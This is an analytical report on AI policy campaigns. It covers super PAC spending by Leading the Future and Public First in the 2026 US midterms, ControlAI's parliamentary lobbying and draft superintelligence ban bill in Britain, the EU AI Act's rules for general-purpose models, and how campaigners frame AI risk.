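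Four people supplied nearly all the money in the main committee. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles federal filings, shows that the committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. All other donors combined gave about half a million dollars.

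The committee sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission between December and February. It sent them another $10 million each between April and June and had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A state committee in Florida received $3 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

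The network has announced much higher totals than its filings show. It claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026). The main committee's report to the Federal Election Commission shows $50.3 million for that period (FEC, 2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the committee and its affiliates at $50.8 million. Some of the remaining $74 million may have gone to Build American AI, and some was probably only pledged, since a later report describes the network's $140 million as "committed" and Brockman eventually backed out of a large gift.

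It is harder to see who the committees paid. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, says in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) that it filed a complaint in May alleging that Think Big and American Mission hid their spending by paying suppliers through shell companies.

### Public First's money

Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican who also served in Congress, launched Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Its central organization, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit Public First Action, funds Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. A third super PAC, also called Public First, collects donations from individuals and passes most of them on.

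The table traces the money of the two committees that spend on candidates, using figures from Transformer and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Committee | Raised by 30 September 2026 | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million |

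About 80% of their money therefore came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't publish its donors. Anthropic is the only large donor whose name is public, and it barred the nonprofit from spending its donation on elections. If Public First Action kept to that condition, the $23.3 million came from other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made the same deduction earlier in the year, when the sum was $5.5 million. Leading the Future was more open, because its super PACs got their money from named donors.

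### How much Anthropic gave

Anthropic has disclosed $40 million in donations to Public First Action. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 22 July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Reports of its donations range from $20 million to half of everything the group raised, and the total can't be determined from federal filings.

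Sources disagree mostly because of timing. Those that put Anthropic's contributions at $20 million either predate its July gift or overlook it. Scripps News reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But the group announced the $80 million at the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. With the July gift, the total would be at least $100 million and Anthropic's share at most 40%.

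Anthropic said the July money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government. Public First Action could spend it on lobbying or on ads about AI policy, which would leave more of its other donors' money for elections.

The company also gave $900,000 to California Democratic Party committees and voter-turnout efforts shortly before the election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which cites a state filing. This brings the company's disclosed gifts to $40.9 million.

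Anthropic's executives and employees separately gave their own money. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.15 million in combined donations from Amodei and five employees.

### Guardrails Alliance and Meta

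Democratic organizers founded a smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, in June 2026 with support from tech workers. It campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against the political spending of AI billionaires. It had less than $400,000 at the end of June but later spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and Montana Republican Aaron Flint. Both lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

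One of Meta's own committees, the American Technology Excellence Project, aims partly to counter state regulation of AI, Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker of public disclosures, counted $1.9 million of spending by Meta's committees up to 22 June, compared with $26.3 million by Leading the Future and $18.9 million by Public First.

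### The race for New York's 12th district

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who introduced the RAISE Act, than on anyone else. In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. The primary would almost certainly decide the seat because the district is so heavily Democratic. WYSU (2026) called the primary a major battle in "the proxy war over federal AI regulation".

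Leading the Future made Bores its first target. It said it supported the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed, which Bores wrote, but it opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stronger one. Think Big's first ad, in December 2025, criticized him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level.

Jobs and Democracy responded by attacking Think Big's donors. In one of its ads, the narrator says, "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat," and then connects the billionaires to immigration raids. The lines that NBC News quotes from the ad don't mention AI. The attack could appeal to Manhattan Democrats who disliked Trump's donors, whether or not they had an opinion on AI safety frameworks.

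Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts the Think Big committee's spending against Bores at $8.16 million. The Jobs and Democracy filings show $15.03 million spent in his favor, though some reports give $13.2 million. The primary was over by June, so the difference between those last two totals must come from late or corrected filings or different counting methods, not new spending.

A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Micah Lasher, another assemblyman in the race. Another super PAC, DREAM NYC, supported Bores. It received $500,000 from Anthropic researcher Daniel Ziegler and a single $200,000 donation from OpenAI's staff, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing* (2026).

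Lasher won on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg 11%, according to HR NEWS (2026).

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, wrote that "Big Tech's coffers" had buried Bores. This claim is misleading because Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Think Big spent to stop him. Support from Hochul, Bloomberg and retiring congressman Jerry Nadler could also easily have been worth four points to Lasher in a crowded primary. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as the candidate the AI industry feared. Nobody knows how he would have done without either network's spending.

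The race did help Public First raise money. At the end of June it said it had received $20 million in the previous ten days, and its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's spending.

It also led two donors to stop funding Leading the Future. In September, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after strong protests from OpenAI employees. That gift would have exceeded Think Big's total spending on candidates in the election. In mid-October, the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. Conway had given just $500,000, but he was the network's only named Democratic funder.

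### Why most of the money went to primaries

The networks spent most of their money before the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records, put their primary spending at $50.7 million, according to HR NEWS. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

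In many districts one party is sure to win in November, so its primary decides who goes to Congress. Fewer people vote in primaries, and many of them know little about the candidates, so advertising can make more of a difference. Think Big spent more than $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in two such districts near Chicago. Primaries are also less risky for a network that wants allies in both parties. If it helps a Republican beat a Democrat in November, it may alienate Democrats whose support it could need a few months later.

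Sledge thinks the industry held back because the public had turned against data centers and AI itself. This is plausible for Leading the Future, which had $34 million in October and chose not to spend most of it. It doesn't explain why Public First also held back, since its message was popular. Carson had said in July that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but it backed only 17 candidates. A shortage of money may have been part of the reason, because its two candidate committees had only $1.3 million between them at the end of September.

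The ads often avoided AI even in the primaries. ArcaMax quotes an ad funded by Public First that praises Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, for her loyalty to Trump, and one funded by Leading the Future that praises Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. Such ads may make a member of Congress grateful to the group that paid for them, but a candidate's win after they run doesn't show what voters think about AI policy.

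### The November results

A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit gives the commonly cited figures for the election. The table compares them with the independent expenditures the networks reported to the federal government, meaning spending that urges people to vote for or against a candidate. Leading the Future's federal figure comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and Public First's is the sum of the figures for its two candidate committees in Transformer's tracker.

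| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in federal filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Public First reported the $63 million figure itself, and NDTV Profit gives no source for the $54 million figure. Both figures could be correct, because super PACs also pay for staff and polling, and nonprofits run issue ads. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which federal candidate filings don't cover.

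The gap is much larger for Public First, at about $37 million. Issue ads and lobbying paid for by Anthropic could account for much of that, though Public First hasn't published a breakdown. If they do, the Bloomberg report is wrong to describe the whole $63 million as money for candidates. The filings are the better basis for comparison, and they show that Leading the Future spent about 40% more than Public First on candidates.

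Two state legislators known for AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. The Bloomberg report credits both victories partly to Public First. Jobs and Democracy spent $599,445 against Rutinel's Republican opponent, Gabe Evans. Neither of Public First's candidate committees reported any spending on Wiener's race, so any help it gave him took another form.

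In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Early reports put the network's spending on Graham at $4.1 million or $4.8 million. Citation Needed later counted $5.2 million, about half of it from Building the Future. The network also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republicans who narrowly lost House races, one in North Carolina and one in Montana.

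### What the win rates say

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of their races, and those backed by Public First won 59%. These rates are weak evidence of which network was more effective. Leading the Future mostly chose candidates in safe seats, including many with little record on AI. A committee that backed 40 such candidates could expect nearly all of them to win even if its ads had no effect. Public First backed fewer candidates, so each loss lowered its win rate more, and it spent over half of its candidate money on Bores.

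The national swing to the Democrats also distorted the results. Graham, Flint and Laurie Buckhout, the North Carolina candidate, were all Republicans, and all lost. The swing hurt Public First too. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican committee spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and another $740,000 opposing Daniel Franzese, a fellow Republican. Singer then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, whom Think Big had supported with about $310,000. That counts as a loss for Public First and a win for Leading the Future, although the national mood probably mattered more than either group's ads.

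Some coverage made the defeats sound worse than they were. The summary of *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) states that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That could be true of close races but not overall, because the two networks together lost at most 14 of their 65 candidates from both parties.

Winning candidates didn't always share their backers' views. Byron Donalds, the Florida Republican whom Leading the Future backed for governor, publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom Think Big backed with $1.1 million, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

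### What voters thought of AI

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI "will harm society more than it will help", in the words of the Bloomberg report. The question was about AI's effect on society, not about whether voters supported a particular law, feared a catastrophe or had chosen a candidate because of AI.

In an exit poll reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That figure combines two subjects, so voters angry about their electricity bills and voters who feared human extinction could both have given that answer. Data centers were the more immediate issue in many places, and 43 cities voted to restrict them on election day.

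Several winners and campaigners read the Democratic victory as a rejection of the technology industry. The polls are consistent with that reading but don't prove it. In a Pew survey from late 2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, so concern alone can't explain why one party did so much better. That concern may have helped Democrats because voters associated Trump and his party with the industry. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China in AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

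Public First wants to make AI a major issue in 2028 races from the presidency down to state legislatures, according to a memo described in the Russian-language article *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). In 2027, it wants to campaign for federal AI laws that leave states free to write their own. In the memo, the group also warns that Leading the Future still has $30 million in the bank.

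## Campaigns in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, one small group has persuaded more than a hundred lawmakers to call for AI regulation, but the government still hasn't introduced a bill. In the European Union, binding rules for the most capable AI models have applied since August 2025. Advocates there began earlier and worked on a law that was already going through the legislative process. In late 2023 they nearly lost the rules for the most capable models, which they cared about most.

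### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started its British campaign in late 2024, so it wrote to as many lawmakers as it could. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the method from her own work as one of its policy advisers:

1. ControlAI asks a lawmaker for a meeting, where two of its staff usually explain why people might lose control of superintelligence.
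2. They ask the lawmaker to support a short public statement. It cites experts' warnings about extinction, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and urges the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.
3. They suggest what the lawmaker could do next, such as ask a minister a question or speak in a debate. García Martínez began raising this earlier in meetings after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"
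4. Constituents use an online tool to email their own MPs about the same issue.
5. ControlAI offers supporters amendments and a complete draft bill to introduce.

By February 2026 García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings. Of the 140 that were first briefings, 42% were with MPs, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the British lawmakers the group briefs go on to support the campaign, according to ControlAI (2026).

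She writes that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, they began introducing their colleagues, and she says the message is now spreading "faster and faster". But by the published totals, growth has slowed. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025 and had 125 on 5 May 2026, a gain of about five a month, which is below its earlier average. Its staff may have been busy with the draft bill by then.

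### How much the signatures are worth

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranked it at or near the top for speed. The analysis discloses a conflict of interest: its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found.

It also overstates the campaign's progress. It counts from December 2024, although García Martínez says her first meetings were in September. It also groups all 125 lawmakers together, but 32 of them sit in devolved legislatures, which don't vote on bills at Westminster. Only about half of the other 93 are MPs, or roughly 46 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year, though it had a much more familiar cause and a sympathetic press.

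Emails from constituents seem to have mattered less than briefings. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced five to ten signatures. PauseAI may have had more success with the same tactic. In 2025, its British members emailed their MPs about an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge, and 60 parliamentarians signed it, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. But signing that letter only meant criticizing one company over one model.

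The demands in ControlAI's statement are modest. Labour had already promised binding regulation in its 2024 election manifesto, and the statement doesn't mention a ban, so an MP could sign it and still oppose ControlAI's main goal. Some supporters also have other concerns. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who is leading the campaign, told Fortune (2026) that Britain was being left behind in AI development and needed to keep a stake in it.

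The signatures led to activity in Parliament, where the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In the first, Lord Fairfax warned that Britain might have only about five years to protect itself, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Hunt opened the second, on an international moratorium, by thanking ControlAI for its support.

In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

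### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported for TIME that ControlAI wrote the bill and had also advised on the Sanders–Casar bill in Congress. ControlAI itself says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and Sobel thanked the group in the Commons.

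The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, ControlAI's published draft, defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage British security because of its ability to overpower, evade or sideline the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who developed one, on purpose or recklessly, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

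Nobody can safely test whether an AI system could defeat an army, so the draft also restricts the steps that might lead to such a system. Ministers would have to write rules to stop developers from materially improving four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers. The draft would also ban automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI. The penalties would be the same as for superintelligence.

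These rules would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. For example, a British lab might train a model to break into computer networks so that banks could find their own weaknesses. If the training was meant to make the model much better at hacking without human help, the lab could be guilty of facilitating superintelligence, and intended benefits are no defence under the draft. The draft would restrict a good deal of ordinary research, although Miotti, whose organization wrote it, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a ban isn't about AI in general.

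The draft also contains mistakes that government lawyers would have to fix. For example, the penalty clause for ignoring the required precautions refers to section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9).

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech proposing a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out, because they get little parliamentary time. The Commons considers them on a few Fridays a year, usually after other members' bills. If time runs out before debate on a bill begins, a single MP can stop it that day by objecting. Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first debate on its principle, for Friday 13 November.

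Acting alone, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, took an earlier AI bill through its third reading in the Lords in May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023). The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved that month for the general election, and he had to start again in 2025.

Sobel's bill was more useful as publicity. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because it explicitly asks for one. The government replied that the bill was the wrong approach. It was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks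 (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

A campaign like this can succeed if the government adopts its proposal. Friends of the Earth began asking for a climate law in 2005, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a bill within 18 months of the campaign's launch, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But ControlAI has no equivalent to that campaign's coalition of more than a hundred organizations or the about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs.

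### The government's missing AI bill

Labour promised a much milder law than Sobel's. Peter Kyle, its first technology secretary after the 2024 election, had said that the party would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In July 2024 the new government said it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but no bill followed.

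Ministers have since avoided saying whether they will legislate on AI. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, declined to speculate on legislation and said that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that when peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister talked instead about a "regulation for growth" bill.

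Both ministers also cited the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on companies' cooperation. Kyle's promised law could have given it that power.

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's report covered threats to human rights, a much broader subject than catastrophic risk. The government normally has to respond to a committee's report but doesn't have to adopt its recommendations. According to Mondaq, there had been no progress on an AI bill under Burnham.

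AI companies have had much better access to ministers than ControlAI. In official records for late 2024 and 2025, lgonza counted 314 AI-related meetings at the technology department alone, with nearly nine industry voices for every one from outside the industry. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in any department, although it also briefed the Prime Minister's office. This gap shows a weakness in ControlAI's approach, which has won over many backbenchers but few of the people who decide what Parliament debates. It doesn't show that the companies caused the delay, because a government that wants investment would meet them anyway.

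### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft mainly regulated AI by how it was used, so a system that screened job applicants would have faced strict requirements and a spam filter almost none. It had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

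The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, tried to close this gap. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2021 that a law that regulated AI by its use would miss systems with no single use, and would leave the legal duties with small European firms that had built on an American company's model and couldn't inspect it. This argument could appeal to officials who had never thought about human extinction. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted most of the duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose.

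The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, at first favoured the companies' position. A draft from November 2021 said that a general-purpose system wouldn't by itself be subject to the Act. In May 2022 the French government, which was chairing the talks, proposed duties for such systems, and the Council accepted a version of them that December. ChatGPT wasn't released until 30 November 2022, so it can't have prompted the French proposal. Advocates probably deserve some credit for getting the subject into the text, along with the academics and consumer groups who made similar arguments.

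ChatGPT helps explain why the European Parliament voted for stricter rules in June 2023. The rules would have required developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models, to test them and reduce foreseeable risks.

### France, Germany and Italy object

In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on AI models themselves. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Two AI startups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying technology. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in the company.

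The companies had a reasonable worry. A rule that costs Google a few lawyers could take up much of a startup's management time. But the worry supported lighter rules for smaller developers better than it supported having no rules for anyone. The Future Society had already proposed duties that increased with a model's capabilities, and the deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 used two tiers:

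| | All general-purpose models | Models with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | The same, plus safety testing, reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents and protection against theft |
| Open models | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is safe enough to be an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could fall under the European rules for systemic risk but not under SB 53.

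France and its allies kept most small developers out of the upper tier and won exemptions for open models. The advocates got legal duties backed by penalties of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Several members were angry because they had heard for months that weaker rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies. The deal made that argument look much weaker, though it didn't disprove Mistral's complaints about cost.

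### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify exactly how. A code of practice fills in the details. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it is following the law, while one that refuses must show this another way.

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code with comments from nearly a thousand participants. This gave nonprofits a formal place in the process, though campaigners against corporate lobbying complained that big developers got separate meetings with the drafters. The main disputes were about which risks companies must always assess and whether outsiders must test their models. Companies said early drafts went beyond the Act. Civil-rights groups objected when the third draft made it optional to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination.

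The final code, published on 10 July 2025, requires developers of models with systemic risk to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. AI safety groups therefore did better than civil-rights groups, whose main concerns became less central to the code.

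OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral's signature is surprising given its 2023 campaign, but signing may have added little burden, since the company would otherwise have had to prove compliance without the code.

### The 2026 omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on important parts of the Act. That November the Commission proposed a narrower delay as part of an omnibus, a package that changes several laws at once. Digital-rights groups led the opposition to it because the package also affected privacy law.

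The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for uses such as medical devices. It also banned AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The delay did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied for almost a year. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models in August 2026.

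The EU's AI Act began with rules on uses, and duties on powerful models were added later. The duties on models nevertheless took effect before those on high-risk uses, so job applicants have to wait longer for protection from automated screening. So far, advocates worried about catastrophe have fared better than people worried about everyday harm.

### Agendas, money and lobbying registers

In Britain a campaign has to persuade the government, because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable and usually have a majority. The Sobel bill could gain another hundred supporters and still not get a debate. If ministers changed their minds, they could pass a frontier AI law far more easily than Congress could, because they would face no presidential veto or 60-vote rule.

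In the European Union, normally only the Commission can propose a law, but the Parliament and Council can both rewrite it. This gave both advocates and opponents several chances to influence whether the AI Act would cover general-purpose models. Two opponents, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could endanger the whole chapter on these models by persuading only a few large governments.

Election spending matters much less in Britain and the European Union than in the United States. Britain limits what parties, candidates and outside campaigners can spend, and most EU countries also limit spending or give parties generous public funding. Neither has an AI campaign-spending network comparable to Leading the Future or Public First, so AI companies and their critics mostly compete for meetings with policymakers.

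Britain's lobbying register contains very little about those meetings. It covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior officials for paying clients. The analysis by lgonza found 12 AI organizations that used such consultants. ControlAI isn't on the register because it lobbies for itself, and companies' own lobbyists aren't on it for the same reason. Ministers publish their meetings with outside groups, but ordinary MPs don't have to, so the figures for ControlAI's briefings come from ControlAI.

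Companies and nonprofits in the EU's Transparency Register estimate their yearly lobbying costs and list the laws they want to influence. Nonprofits must also name their largest contributors. Members of the European Parliament and senior Commission officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists. American lobbying reports give more regular spending figures, but the European register often has more information about who funds a nonprofit. The register's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover lobbying of national governments. It wouldn't show what Mistral told ministers in Paris in 2023, although those conversations may have mattered more than any meeting in Brussels.

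## How the campaigns describe the risk and build coalitions across parties

Campaigners choose their words to suit the audience and the bill. ControlAI tells British lawmakers that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) didn't mention catastrophic risk in its 2025 letter asking US senators to limit chip exports. Their wording affects who joins the campaign and sometimes what the law covers.

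### Six descriptions of the danger

The bluntest description of the risk is human extinction. In a 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) promotes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its argument.

Bills usually define a catastrophe by its size and cause. SB 1047 covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons used "in a manner that results in mass casualties". A legislator could vote for such a bill without believing that AI might kill everyone.

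The campaign for chip controls relied on national security arguments. Representative Brian Mast's committee announced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which ARI endorsed, as a way to "Secure America's Technological Dominance".

The child safety argument was most useful against federal preemption of state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports a poll of 1,022 voters on the proposed ten-year moratorium on those laws. Half of Republicans opposed the moratorium and 31% supported it, but 68% agreed that Congress shouldn't block state laws because doing so "could roll back protections for kids and teens from online dangers". The second question included a reason to agree, so its wording may explain some of the difference.

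Unions and some academics prefer to talk about jobs. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) write in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that "AI safety cannot be divorced from labor market dynamics and economic justice". The public increasingly shares this worry. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025.

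The last framing is corporate accountability. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored SB 1047, told The American Prospect that "the public doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate themselves". People who fear different harms can all accept this argument, so it is useful for holding a mixed coalition together.

### What a broader message can cost

Allies who join a campaign for other reasons may be satisfied by a law that doesn't address the original risk. For example, the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause spares state laws that protect minors, so a group that cared only about children could accept it, but a group worried about catastrophe would lose the state laws it had campaigned for.

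Each of the other framings has a similar weakness. Voters who fear for their jobs may want retraining or a tax on robots, neither of which makes a dangerous model safer. Chip controls could speed up American labs. Even a definition of catastrophic harm can miss the problem. For example, SB 53's rules on loss of control would usually not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### The case for talking about extinction

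ControlAI and MIRI talk about extinction because it is the danger that worries them. A lawmaker who has heard only about terrorists using chatbots will probably write rules about that, and those rules may do nothing about a company that loses control of its own system. Being open about this also protects a group's reputation, since a legislator who later discovers that a child-safety campaigner was really worried about human extinction may feel misled.

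There is some evidence that the campaigns' descriptions of the risk persuade people in meetings. ControlAI says about half the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and MIRI's book convinced at least one member of Congress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of 89 people at a Harvard talk about the book in March 2026. People new to the subject gave higher estimates of the risk after the talk, but they had chosen to attend, and the survey had no control group.

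At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in autumn 2026, one senator asked, "Should we just make RSI [recursive self-improvement] illegal?", according to a viewer's notes quoted by thezvi. The viewer thought the senators understood why people might lose control of systems that design their successors, though not necessarily "to the extent of talking about xrisk" (existential risk). Advocates may therefore be able to explain how they fear control could be lost without first persuading lawmakers that the result would be extinction.

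### The case against leading with it

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warning about extinction is a poor way to mobilize the public, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. An AI takeover, which nobody has experienced, is harder for a parent to imagine than a chatbot harming a teenager.

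They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and extinction last.

This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows which messages people preferred, but a message can rank low and still persuade someone. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also sharply lower the average. In the mental health theme, a message about AI as "a good therapist" did so poorly that leaving it out raised the theme's score to about zero. The paper also argues for the strategy that the test supports, and its authors work for organizations that campaign or advise campaigners. In the paper's focus groups, people who worried about jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, and many thought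 it was up to them to retrain.

### Randomized tests

Social Change Lab, a British research group, wrote in its Manifund funding appeal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it wanted to study a "mobilization gap" between concern about AI and action. In a randomized trial published in March 2026, the lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job loss 58 and extinction 14. The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that the extinction message had no effect. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

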